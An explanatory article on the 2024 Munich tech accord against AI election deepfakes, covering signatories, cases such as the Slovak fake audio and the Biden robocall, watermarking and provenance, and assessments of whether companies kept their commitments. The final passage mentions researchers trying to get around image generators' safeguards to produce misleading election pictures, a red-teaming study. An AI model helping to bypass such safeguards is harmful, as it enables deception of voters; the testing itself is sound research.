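# The 2024 Munich Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in Elections

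## What was the accord, and who signed it?

The AI Elections Accord was an agreement among technology companies about AI-generated fakes aimed at voters. Its full name was the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. Twenty companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of heads of state and military and intelligence officials. Seven more organisations joined later that year. The signatories made eight commitments, to run "through 2024", on making, detecting, labelling and responding to such fakes. The AI Elections Accord's own text, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), describes the agreement as a "voluntary framework of principles and actions". *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024) noted on the day of the announcement that the signatories had not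 explained how the accord would be enforced.

The accord targeted what its signatories called Deceptive AI Election Content. The term covers convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that misinform voters about when, where and how to vote. The typical example is a deepfake, which is realistic audio, video or imagery, made or altered with AI, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. An AI-generated picture of an official-looking notice with the wrong polling date would also count, even though it shows no person.

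### Why early 2024

The election calendar explains much of the timing. According to the signatories, more than 40 countries and more than four billion people had a vote in 2024. Other counts were higher, presumably because they included different kinds of election. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) reports more than 50 countries holding national elections, and LG AI Research's *AI Elections Accord* (2024) gives a figure of 76 nations.

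Convincing fakes had also become cheap. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), the company's president, Brad Smith, described how colleagues used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, neither of which he speaks. His voice and lip movements matched the words. In January 2024, weeks before the launch, a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

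In the best-known case, a video circulated on 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The conversation never took place. The video was crude, a still picture of the two with poor sound and subtitles, but it spread. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it on the messaging app Telegram at 12:05. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about three in the afternoon. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP began work at 3:45 and published their debunking shortly before ten that night. One of them put the total at more than 100,000 views. Attempts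 to trace the maker got no further than a private Telegram account.

Šimečka led in the exit polls but lost to Robert Fico, who had campaigned on ending military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators called it the first election swung by deepfakes. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, consider that explanation too simple. Many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them, so the polls probably understated his vote. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and after years of pro-Russian campaigns online, more than half already believed stories about election manipulation. These factors could well explain the result without the deepfake, but they don't prove that it had no effect, and De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that they do. They note that the clip came out during the pre-election silence period, when Slovak media may not discuss election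 news, and that prominent politicians helped to spread it.

Taiwan voted on 13 January 2024. That day a group with links to the Chinese Communist Party, which Microsoft calls Storm-1376 and others call Spamouflage, posted audio in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, endorsed one of the presidential candidates. Gou had dropped out of the race in November and endorsed nobody. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) rated the voice as probably AI-generated, and called the wider campaign the first case its analysts had seen of a state using AI content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube acted before the clips reached many people, according to Microsoft, which gave no viewing figures. (By the time the report came out, in April, Microsoft and YouTube's owner, Google, had both signed the accord.)

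Taiwanese fact-checkers had found a few other deepfakes earlier in the campaign. In one, a 58-second recording emailed to news outlets in August 2023, a voice like candidate Ko Wen-je's accused a rival's team of paying people to attend a welcome party in the United States. But in *Seeing is not believing*, an analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center from the last month before the vote, Li reported that most of the false pictures and videos were still "cheap fakes", such as photoshopped documents and old footage with new captions. The threat the companies addressed in Munich was real, but the evidence from early 2024 suggests it was still much smaller than the threat from older kinds of deception. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that cheap fakes can serve the same purposes, but their definition covers only AI-generated content.

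### How it came about

Smith's account for Microsoft dates the idea to the end of 2023, when deepfakes had become a common topic in the world's capitals but few people were working together to address them. A draft leaked to the Washington Post three days before the launch. According to the Post's report, which Stars and Stripes (2024) carried, Google, Microsoft and Meta had developed the text with OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok. The reporters compared it to a pledge made at the White House in July 2023, in which the same companies and several others promised to try to identify and label AI-generated content.

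X, formerly Twitter, had not joined at that point. It had joined by that Friday, which surprised people because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its content moderation teams. Executives from eight companies announced the accord in Munich: the six behind the draft, plus Amazon and IBM. The other twelve companies also signed it.

The Munich Security Conference hosted the accord's launch, where its chairman, Christoph Heusgen, spoke of being proud "to offer a platform for technology companies". The conference later called itself the accord's convener. Its *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* describes that role as coordinating and supporting the signatories and holding events for them, including a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a 25-person roundtable in Munich in February 2025. The description does not include checking whether the companies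 kept their promises.

Four politicians spoke at the launch. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, had Slovakia in mind. Greek campaigning stops at midnight on the Friday before a vote, and he described a deepfake that surfaces on the Saturday, when the victim has "no way of responding" (Prime Minister of Greece, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ participation at an event organised by technology companies*, 2024). He called the accord a clear step in the right direction but said it could not replace the European Union's duty to regulate. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, welcomed voluntary action but also promised to "insist on full compliance with all the laws" (Munich Security Conference, 2024). Mark Warner, chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, highlighted the companies' willingness to work on provenance and watermarking. Eva Maydell, a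 member of the European Parliament, spoke of why "we signed this accord", though no politician or government signed it.

The EU had its Digital Services Act in force and its AI Act close to adoption, so for Mitsotakis and Jourová the accord supplemented legislation. The US Congress, by contrast, had passed no law on AI in politics. The US communications regulator had just confirmed that AI-generated voices in robocalls were illegal, but that ruling did not cover fakes on social media or in campaign advertisements. American voters were therefore more dependent than Europeans on what the companies chose to do.

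### The signatories

In Smith's view, the group was new because it brought together companies whose tools can make deepfakes and companies whose services can spread them. Several of the largest companies belong to both categories. The table sorts the signatories by the part of their business most relevant to the accord.

| Main business | Signed at the launch | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and tools for making content | Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, IBM, Inflection AI, OpenAI, Stability AI | LG AI Research |
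| Both AI models and large online services | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | |
| Social platforms | LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok, X | |
| Security, provenance and detection | McAfee, Trend Micro, Truepic | Gen, TrueMedia |
| Chip design | Arm | |
| Other software and services | Nota | GitHub, Intuit, NetApp, Zefr |

Among the signatories, ElevenLabs makes voice-cloning software, which researchers believed was used to make the fake Biden call. Stability AI is known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Truepic makes software that certifies where a photograph came from, and Nota makes AI tools for newsrooms.

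Seven organizations signed later. Gen owns the antivirus brands Norton and Avast. TrueMedia was a non-profit that offered deepfake detection. LG AI Research, the only Korean signatory, develops AI models for the LG group. GitHub hosts software code, Intuit sells tax and accounting software, NetApp sells data storage, and Zefr helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content on social media. Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn, so three of the 27 signatories belong to one corporate group.

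The accord launched with 20 signatories, listed in the press release, AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), and eventually had 27. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) gives the final total as the launch figure, saying that Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI "and 23 other major technology companies" unveiled the accord in Munich. On 14 May 2024, Senator Mark Warner wrote to every signatory to ask what it was doing, and the list in Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) has 26 names, all but Zefr. The conference itself still counted 23 a week or so later in Munich Security Conference's *MSC Welcomes the “Frontier AI Safety Commitments”* (2024), probably from an old list. Zefr seems to have joined that autumn,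 since its own notice, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), is dated October 2024. By December, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, was writing to all 27.

Midjourney, which makes one of the most popular image generators, never signed. Reporters noticed its absence at once, and the company did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Euronews' *Big Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election disinformation* (2024). The final list, Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, also omits Apple and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was separate from X at the time. TikTok signed, but its parent ByteDance did not sign in its own name. CapCut, a ByteDance video tool, had been used to make the AI-generated news anchors that Microsoft found in campaigns about Taiwanese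 officials.

Telegram's absence from the signatories may be the most awkward, because the Slovak video started there. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok blocked or deleted copies after a warning from Slovakia's media regulator, but the video was still available on Telegram in November 2023, when Kőváry Sólymos published the investigation.

### The technical means

Much of what the companies promised depends on three techniques for distinguishing AI-generated content from other content. The signatories admitted in the accord that no technique or combination of techniques can fully remove the risk.

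Signed metadata is a record stored inside a file. When someone makes or edits a picture, the software records what tool they used, when, and whether AI was involved. It then computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture and signs the record and fingerprint together cryptographically. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if the picture or the record has been changed since signing. The common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe helped to found. Users see the record under the name Content Credentials.

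But the record is easy to lose. A deceiver can strip it out, and ordinary handling can also remove it. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and many platforms discard metadata when a user uploads a file, so a missing record proves nothing. Kőváry Sólymos noted in 2023 that Telegram was one of the last platforms to keep metadata. Even there, the Slovak video's ordinary, unsigned metadata showed only when someone had created the file, which was at most a couple of hours before it appeared on Harabin's channel.

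A watermark is part of the content itself. It may be a visible logo or, like Google's SynthID, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people do not notice but a matching detector can read. A watermark can survive a screenshot that would wipe out metadata, which is why Smith recommended using watermarks and metadata together. But the toolmaker has to add the watermark, so people can avoid it by choosing or building a generator without one. At the time of the launch, even Google did not require customers to use its watermarking, according to Stars and Stripes.

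A classifier is a program that has learned from many real and artificial examples to estimate the probability that AI made a piece of content. It uses only the content itself, so it needs no cooperation from whoever made the fake. It can mistake real content for fake and fake content for real. Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat told Kőváry Sólymos in 2023 that unreliable detection tools had already led people to false conclusions about images. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker who handled the Slovak video, knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio. He consulted outside experts and pointed readers to the passages where the intonation sounded unnatural. The work took about six hours, two days before the vote.

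## What exactly did the companies promise?

The AI Elections Accord is about three pages long. Its preamble sets out a definition and a scope, and is followed by seven goals and eight steps to which the signatories "commit". What the companies promised depends heavily on small words in each part.

### What counts as Deceptive AI Election Content

The definition covers fakes of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders", a group the signatories did not define. Terry Gou, who had left Taiwan's presidential race two months before the fake endorsement, would presumably count as a key stakeholder. AI-generated footage of anonymous poll workers shredding ballots could do a lot of damage, but it seems to fall outside the definition because it shows no key figure and gives no false instructions about voting.

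The definition also covers only audio, video and images, so it leaves out written text, including the answers of the chatbots that several signatories run. Within hours of President Biden's withdrawal from the race on 21 July 2024, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the chatbot on X, with false information about ballot deadlines. Five secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in their states, complained to Elon Musk in a letter that the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) published. X changed the chatbot later that month, as Fernando (2024) reported. X had signed the accord, but it did not cover the mistake. Meta had also signed, and in tests for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, its model Llama 2 answered that Californians can vote by text message, which no US state allows.

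Chatbots still make such mistakes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested them before the 2026 midterms. Its report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 12% of the answers to general questions in English as inaccurate or outdated, which could mislead voters. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day after the correct date.

The same mistake might fall within the definition if a chatbot spoke it aloud, since that would be AI-generated audio with false information about voting. Even then, the accord's commitments on detecting and responding to fakes would probably not apply, because they cover only content intended for public distribution.

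### Which products are in scope

The accord covers content that people make with a signatory's "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms" or its open foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can download and build on. It also covers content that people spread on a signatory's large social or publishing platforms. It excludes research models and demos, as well as models primarily for business customers.

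A single company can have products on both sides of that boundary. Microsoft offers image tools in Copilot and Bing, which anyone can use, and also hosts AI models on Azure, its cloud service. A model that Azure supplied mainly to businesses would be out of scope, even if one of those businesses were a political consultancy. The accord has no threshold for "large-scale" and no test for "primarily", so each company could decide which of its own products were covered.

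The sentence defining the accord's scope also calls for signatories to manage the risks "in line with their own policies and practices", so a platform whose policy was to label deepfakes and leave them up did not have to change that policy.

The accord's seven goals are prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. They contain some of its firmest language, including "reasonable precautions" and "swift and proportionate responses", which O'Brien and Swenson quoted in their launch-day report. Neither phrase appears in the commitments. There is also no separate commitment for the evaluation goal, under which the companies would learn together from what happened.

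### The eight commitments

The accord doesn't assign commitments to particular companies, but you can mostly tell from the wording which companies each one applies to. Commitments about "models in scope" apply to companies that make AI tools, and those about "our online distribution platforms" apply to companies that host what users post. The rest apply to all signatories.

Commitment 1 is to develop and implement technology that reduces the risks, and it has three parts. Signatories would support work on identifying AI-generated images or certifying where content came from, for instance with classifiers, watermarks or signed metadata. They would keep investing in new provenance technology for audio, video and images. And toolmakers would be "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to the realistic content that users generate. This last part matters most to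 voters, because it concerns the files that people make and share. But toolmakers promised only to work toward this, so a company still testing its watermark on 31 December 2024 would have kept the promise.

Commitment 2 also applies to toolmakers and is more plainly worded. They would assess their models to understand how people might abuse them. The assessments are meant to improve each company's controls, but the accord sets no standard for those controls and does not require anyone to publish an assessment or hold back a model that does badly. Brad Smith, writing for Microsoft, associated the first two commitments with blocking abusive prompts and quickly banning users who abuse a service. Those measures are sensible, but the commitments don't include them.

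Under Commitment 3, platforms commit to "seeking to detect" deceptive content that is intended for public distribution and that people could mistake for real. This does not cover a fake shared in a private WhatsApp chat, although WhatsApp's owner, Meta, signed the accord. The accord's suggested methods include using detection software, reading the identifiers that toolmakers attach, letting creators disclose their use of AI, and giving the public a way to report suspected fakes.

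Under commitment 4, platforms would be "seeking to appropriately address" the content they detect, in keeping with free expression and safety. This might mean adopting and publishing a policy, or working to add context so that viewers know AI was involved. Platforms would also pay attention to context in order to protect educational, documentary, artistic, satirical and political expression. Because the commitment applies to content that platforms detect, its effect depends on how much they detect under the previous commitment.

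All signatories committed to sharing best practices and "exploring pathways" to share tools and technical signals after an incident (Commitment 5). A signal could be a digital fingerprint of a known fake, which other platforms could use to find copies. Such signals would probably be the most useful thing for companies to exchange in the last days of a campaign, but the companies promised only to explore ways of sharing them. Microsoft separately promised to share information about the deepfakes it detected.

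Commitment 6 is to be transparent with the public about how the company deals with deceptive content, for example by publishing a policy. The accord doesn't require figures. Commitment 7 is to continue engaging with civil society organisations, academics and other experts through "established channels or events", so a company that already held such meetings could meet the commitment by continuing them. The accord describes the companies' development of their technologies as "independent", so the experts would inform decisions without helping to make them.

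Commitment 8 is to support efforts to make the public more aware of deceptive AI use in elections and more resilient to it. The examples include education campaigns, open-source tools and "otherwise supporting" organisations that do such work, so a donation to a media literacy charity might be enough to meet it.

### How much the wording binds

When the Brennan Center assessed the companies, it had to decide which words to hold them to. Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) distinguishes actions that the accord lists as the means of keeping a commitment from actions that it offers only as examples. Commitment 5 uses the binding form: signatories foster resilience "by sharing best practices", so a company that shared none would have failed. Commitment 3 uses the other form, with its methods after the words "this might include",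 so a company could use some of them, or something else entirely. The Brennan Center applied more scrutiny to the binding wording. (It was binding only as a matter of grammar, since the whole accord was voluntary.)

Even the binding parts leave the companies some discretion. The first part of commitment 1 is a listed action, but the technologies it names are only ones the work "could include". In commitment 5, exploring is as binding as sharing, but a company can explore an idea and then drop it.

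The accord sets no numerical targets, and its only deadline is the end of 2024. It does not specify a reporting format, provide for an auditor, or penalize companies that break their commitments. The Brennan Center recommended that any future accord set standards of evidence and fund independent audits.

The companies also did not promise to remove anything, as O'Brien and Swenson pointed out on the day of the launch. Any commitments to remove content came from the companies' own policies. Meta already had a rule against false information about the dates, places and methods of voting, whether or not AI had made it. On the day it signed the accord, Microsoft promised to "act quickly to remove and ban" such content from LinkedIn, its gaming network and other services. It also planned an appeals process for users who thought it had made a mistake, and opened a web page where candidates could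 report deepfakes of themselves.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The fake Biden call of January 2024 came a few weeks before the accord, but it is a useful test of the text because investigators worked out nearly every step. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, gives the sequence. On the morning of Saturday 20 January, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew AI tools. The magician used ElevenLabs' software to make two versions for $150 and sent them back an hour and a quarter later.

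Kramer then gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters, and told it to display the number of a local Democrat running a campaign to write in Biden's name. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, the company had placed 9,581 calls. The voice told people to "save your vote for the November election", as though voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

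The recording easily fits the definition because it was AI-generated audio that faked the president's voice and misled people about how they could vote. ElevenLabs' tool would also have been in scope, since it was on a public website. Under commitments 1 and 2, the company would have had to assess its model for this kind of abuse and work toward marking the audio. But someone answering a call can't inspect a file's metadata, and ordinary phones don't check for watermarks.

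Tracing did help after the robocall. The voice-fraud company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs' technology in the recording, and within a week of the calls ElevenLabs had traced and suspended the account, according to a source cited by Fortune (2024). GZERO Media reported that in February ElevenLabs added a list of "no-go voices" to stop users cloning the voices of candidates for president or prime minister in the US and UK. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a broader version, which screens uploaded samples for the voices of public officials, candidates and celebrities. Such a block might have stopped someone from making the robocall with ElevenLabs' tool, but no commitment in the accord calls for one.

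The commitments on platforms would not have applied to the recording, which travelled through two calling companies, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, and a telephone carrier, Lingo Telecom. None of the three signed the accord, and a telephone network isn't an online distribution platform.

Authorities did use existing law against the people responsible, with mixed results. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The offence was displaying a false caller number with intent to defraud and cause harm, which would also have been illegal if a human had done the impersonation. Lingo had settled in August for $1 million.

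In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but described them as a warning about AI. According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), the defence also argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, so the voter suppression law did not apply. The defence added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

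In a civil suit, however, a federal court ordered Kramer in November 2025 to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned similar schemes nationwide. According to the League of Women Voters, which sued alongside the voters, the court found violations of the Voting Rights Act, a federal law on telephone calls and two state laws on political messages. The court ruled by default because Kramer never appeared, so nobody contested the evidence. The two calling companies had already settled and agreed to take steps against misleading robocalls.

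Kramer told reporters that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC (Insurance Journal, 2025). The law allows him to wait before paying the FCC's fine. *FCC v. AT&T* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling under which nobody has to pay such a fine until the Justice Department has won a jury trial. The department has five years from the FCC's order to sue, so its deadline in Kramer's case is September 2029.

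Most of these penalties rested on laws about telephone calls. If Kramer had posted the recording on a social network, the FCC could not have fined him for a false caller number, and the platform's promises would have mattered much more.

### A fake video on a signatory's platform

Suppose someone makes a convincing fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime two days before an election, strips the metadata and posts it publicly on a signatory's platform. The table shows how the accord would apply to the video at each stage.

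| Stage | What the company has promised | What it may decline to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes the video with a signatory's public tool | To assess the model for such misuse and work toward marking its output | Block the request, or have a mark in place by a given date |
| The video reaches the platform | To seek to detect it | Scan every upload, or use any particular method |
| The platform concludes that it is fake | To seek to address it "appropriately" | Remove it, label it, or act before polling day |
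| Copies appear on other platforms | To share best practices and explore ways to share signals | Send the other companies a fingerprint of the video |
| The election is over | To be open about how it deals with such content | Publish anything about this video |

If the tool came from a company that never signed, such as Midjourney, the top row falls away and everything depends on the platform.

Detection is the hardest stage. The metadata is gone, and the person who posted the video is unlikely to disclose that AI made it. A watermark may have survived, but the platform needs the matching detector to read it, and toolmakers promised only to explore sharing such tools. Otherwise, the platform must rely on a classifier, which may be wrong, or a report from a user. A platform that offered only a button for reporting fakes could reasonably say that it had kept commitment 3.

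Once the platform has found the video, it applies its own policy. Microsoft's separate promise suggests that LinkedIn would remove the video. Another signatory could label it, or decide that it was satire and leave it alone, and still comply with the accord. The accord sets no time limit for a response, even though a response after the vote is of little use to the candidate.

### Why the drafters left so much room

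Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the flexibility to O'Brien and Swenson. He argued that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant as a "straitjacket". A detailed rule on removing posts would not apply to Arm, which designs chips, and would hardly apply to a voice-cloning company that hosts no public feed. O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness probably helped persuade such a varied group to sign. It may have been decisive for X, whose owner calls himself a "free speech absolutist" and whose chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, stressed free speech in her statement on signing.

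Clegg also doubted that companies could find everything that might mislead someone, and called the attempt "whack-a-mole". Detection tools are unreliable, which supports his view. If the accord had required platforms to remove whatever a classifier flagged, they would have taken down some genuine recordings, perhaps including evidence of a politician's misconduct.

Political speech raises a different problem, because the same technique can be used for deception, satire or ordinary campaigning. Before Indonesia's election in February 2024, a party leader shared a video with the cloned face and voice of Suharto, the country's late dictator. The leader disclosed in the post that the video was made with AI, so it was arguably not deceptive, but some critics still saw it as an attempt to intimidate and sway voters. Reasonable moderators could disagree about how to handle it.

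Legislators have also found it hard to write a rule that catches deception but spares legitimate political speech. In September 2026 a federal judge held that Montana could not enforce its law on election deepfakes against a former state lawmaker and his political action committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*). The judge based the ruling on the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Because the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies, the signatories were free to adopt a stricter rule than Montana's.

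These are good reasons not to require every company to remove every suspected fake, but they don't explain why the accord has no reporting format. Meta, TikTok and X could each have published how many election deepfakes users reported and how many hours the company took to respond, without restricting anyone's speech.

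## Did the companies keep their promises?

By their own accounts, some companies did a good deal and others did very little. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports, which nobody outside the companies checked. The signatories had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, a page of updates on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. Outside groups also tested some of the products, mostly within weeks of the accord's launch.

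### Senator Warner's nine questions

Senator Mark Warner, who had spoken at the accord's launch in Munich, told reporters three months later that it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). On 14 May, his office sent 26 signatories a letter giving them ten days to answer nine questions. Warner asked how they were attaching provenance signals to content, what they had done to educate voters, and how they were helping journalists, candidates and election officials. He also asked about detection tools and how victims of impersonation could report it. Finally, he asked platforms whether they would join a common database of content that broke their rules, which went further than the accord's promise to explore ways of sharing signals. He did not ask directly whether companies had assessed their models for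 misuse (Commitment 2).

The replies to Warner covered 22 of the 26 signatories, counting LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft answered for. Google's was one of the strongest. It reported election information panels on several services, support for a fund for fact-checkers, and €25 million for media literacy programmes. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) contrasts this with the reply from X, which said its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but didn't explain what they did. X also pointed to Community Notes, which lets users write and rate corrections to posts. Trend Micro said it was "potentially open" to sharing information about malicious AI content.

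Warner published the companies' replies on 7 August. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) credits many of them with clear policies and with testing models before release. But Warner found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced those policies, and few had given users a clear way to report impersonation. He was deeply concerned that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about fakes, with the US election less than 100 days away. Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota had not replied.

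### The September updates

The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) contains statements from 14 signatories. Several describe new products or features. In May, TikTok began reading Content Credentials on uploaded images and videos to label those made with AI, and it was starting to attach credentials to content made on TikTok. LinkedIn added an icon users could click to see where a picture came from. McAfee released a detector for AI-generated audio in videos, though it worked only on certain new PCs. Truepic gave the Carter Center's election monitors in Venezuela software to certify their photos and videos.

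Some of the other statements have little to do with election deepfakes. LG AI Research presented ChatEXAONE as progress because it cites its sources, but the assistant is meant to make LG's own employees more productive. Nota reported that dozens of broadcasters, newspapers and magazines had signed up for its AI system, which follows the C2PA standard.

Meta's update includes a change that arguably weakened its labeling. That week, Meta was moving the "AI info" label on content that AI had only edited into the post's menu, where fewer people would presumably see it. Much of that editing is harmless, but people can also make deepfakes by editing real footage. Meta also listed its rule that political advertisers must disclose realistic AI content, which had applied since January 2024, a month before the accord.

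### The replies to the Brennan Center

On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center began asking the signatories to report their progress. It counted 12 replies, but the emails it published come from 11 signatories and Palantir, a software company that had never signed the accord. The twelfth signatory may be LinkedIn, which Microsoft mentioned by name in its reply.

Companies that had also signed the White House's 2023 pledge on AI safety received one email asking about both agreements, and some answered mainly about the White House pledge. Replying for Amazon, Schrantz (2025) described tests of its Nova models for chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks, but did not mention elections. Inflection AI went through the White House commitments one by one but did not address the accord's.

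OpenAI and TikTok supplied figures. In its reply, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and three other politicians in the month before the US election. This is good evidence that a safeguard was working, but OpenAI did not estimate how many such images ChatGPT still produced. TikTok said that, of the videos it removed under its "Integrity & Authenticity" rules in the third quarter of 2024, it found over 97% before anyone reported them. That percentage excludes videos TikTok never found, and the rules cover much more than AI-generated fakes.

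Microsoft's training figures are hard to reconcile. In September, the company reported more than 150 training sessions for over 4,700 people involved in politics. In January, it reported hundreds of sessions for "over three thousand participants". The two totals may cover different kinds of training, but no one was responsible for checking. Microsoft's US awareness campaign was displayed more than 30 million times and led to more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or roughly one visit for every 1,500 displays.

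### How the Brennan Center rated the reports

In each round of reporting, the Brennan Center rated every company on each of the eight commitments. "Met" required specific actions covering the full breadth of the commitment, which usually meant most of the examples in the accord. "Partly met" was for vague or incomplete evidence. "Not met" applied if a company sent no report or left the commitment out of its report. A fourth rating, "not applicable", was for commitments that did not fit a company's business. The center did not expect the chip designer Arm, for example, to have a policy on deepfakes.

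The assessors read the companies' reports and the web pages linked in them, and accepted the claims in good faith without checking them against outside information. They then gave each company a composite score on each commitment, equal to its best rating from any of the three rounds. This is generous, but sensible in one respect, since a company that had described its policy to Warner in May did not have to repeat the description in January.

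The Brennan Center found that 85% of the companies had answered Warner, while fewer than half had posted a website update or answered the Center's own request. The figure for website updates looks wrong, because 14 of the 27 companies posted one, which is slightly more than half. Leaving out Microsoft's subsidiaries, LinkedIn and GitHub, would reduce the 14 to 12, but the 85% seems to include them. On average, the companies' reports addressed 66.4% of the commitments.

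The published summary doesn't total the composite scores, so the following totals come from a count of the Brennan Center's appendix, which lists the scores by company.

| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology to reduce the risks | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2. Assessing models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 3. Detecting deceptive content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
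| 4. Responding to it | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5. Sharing across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 6. Transparency | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7. Engaging civil society and experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 8. Public education | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| **All** | **75** | **59** | **62** | **20** |

Excluding "not applicable", 38% of the ratings were "met", 30% "partly met" and 32% "not met". Google and OpenAI were the only companies to meet all eight commitments. ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok met six each. X met one, partly met four and did not meet three. Gen, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, Nota, Trend Micro and Zefr met none, even though LG AI Research had answered in all three rounds.

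Public education has the most failures, which is surprising because it was one of the easiest commitments to keep and Warner had asked about it directly. Model assessment has the second most, perhaps partly because Warner did not ask about it. Companies that answered only the nine questions would have left it out, and they were not invited to add it until the later rounds.

### What the ratings leave out

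A "not met" rating can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't report what it did. NetApp and Zefr, which never reported, account for 16 of the 62 "not met" ratings. NetApp sells data storage and might have been excused from some commitments if it had replied. Zefr seems to have joined after the first two rounds, so its eight ratings probably all result from one unanswered email. The other 46 are more informative because those companies did report, but left out the commitment or said almost nothing about it.

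The ratings depended heavily on what each company chose to report, as Microsoft and OpenAI show. Neither mentioned model assessments in the first two rounds. In January OpenAI described its network of outside testers and its work with the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, all under the heading of the White House pledge, and the Brennan Center changed its rating from "not met" to "met". Microsoft sent no such list and stayed at "not met". Microsoft may still have tested its models, and OpenAI's testing may not have dealt mainly with elections. Amazon was rated "met" on the same commitment for its general testing of Nova. Inflection AI was also rated "met", although its reply shows little work specific to elections.

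The "met" ratings have a similar weakness, because a company could earn one with a good written policy. X met the commitment on responding to deceptive content because it had rules against misleading media, impersonation and election interference, but the assessors had no evidence of how often it enforced them. GitHub earned its only "met" for banning projects that promote disinformation and removing some that broke the rule, but it didn't say how many it removed.

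The assessors were not always consistent. They rated Google's September update "partly met" on public education because it was vague, then rated its January email "met", even though the email only pointed back to that update. This did not affect Google's composite score, since its reply to Warner had already earned a "met", but the inconsistency suggests that small differences between companies' scores don't mean much.

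### Tests of the products

Outside tests avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on what a company chooses to report. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried to make misleading pictures about the US election with four image generators. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts, half about Trump and Biden in compromising situations and half about election fraud or voter intimidation. If a plain request didn't work, they tried to get around the tool's safeguards. A tool failed a test if at least two of three researchers thought the picture looked realistic and at least two thought it could mislead people.

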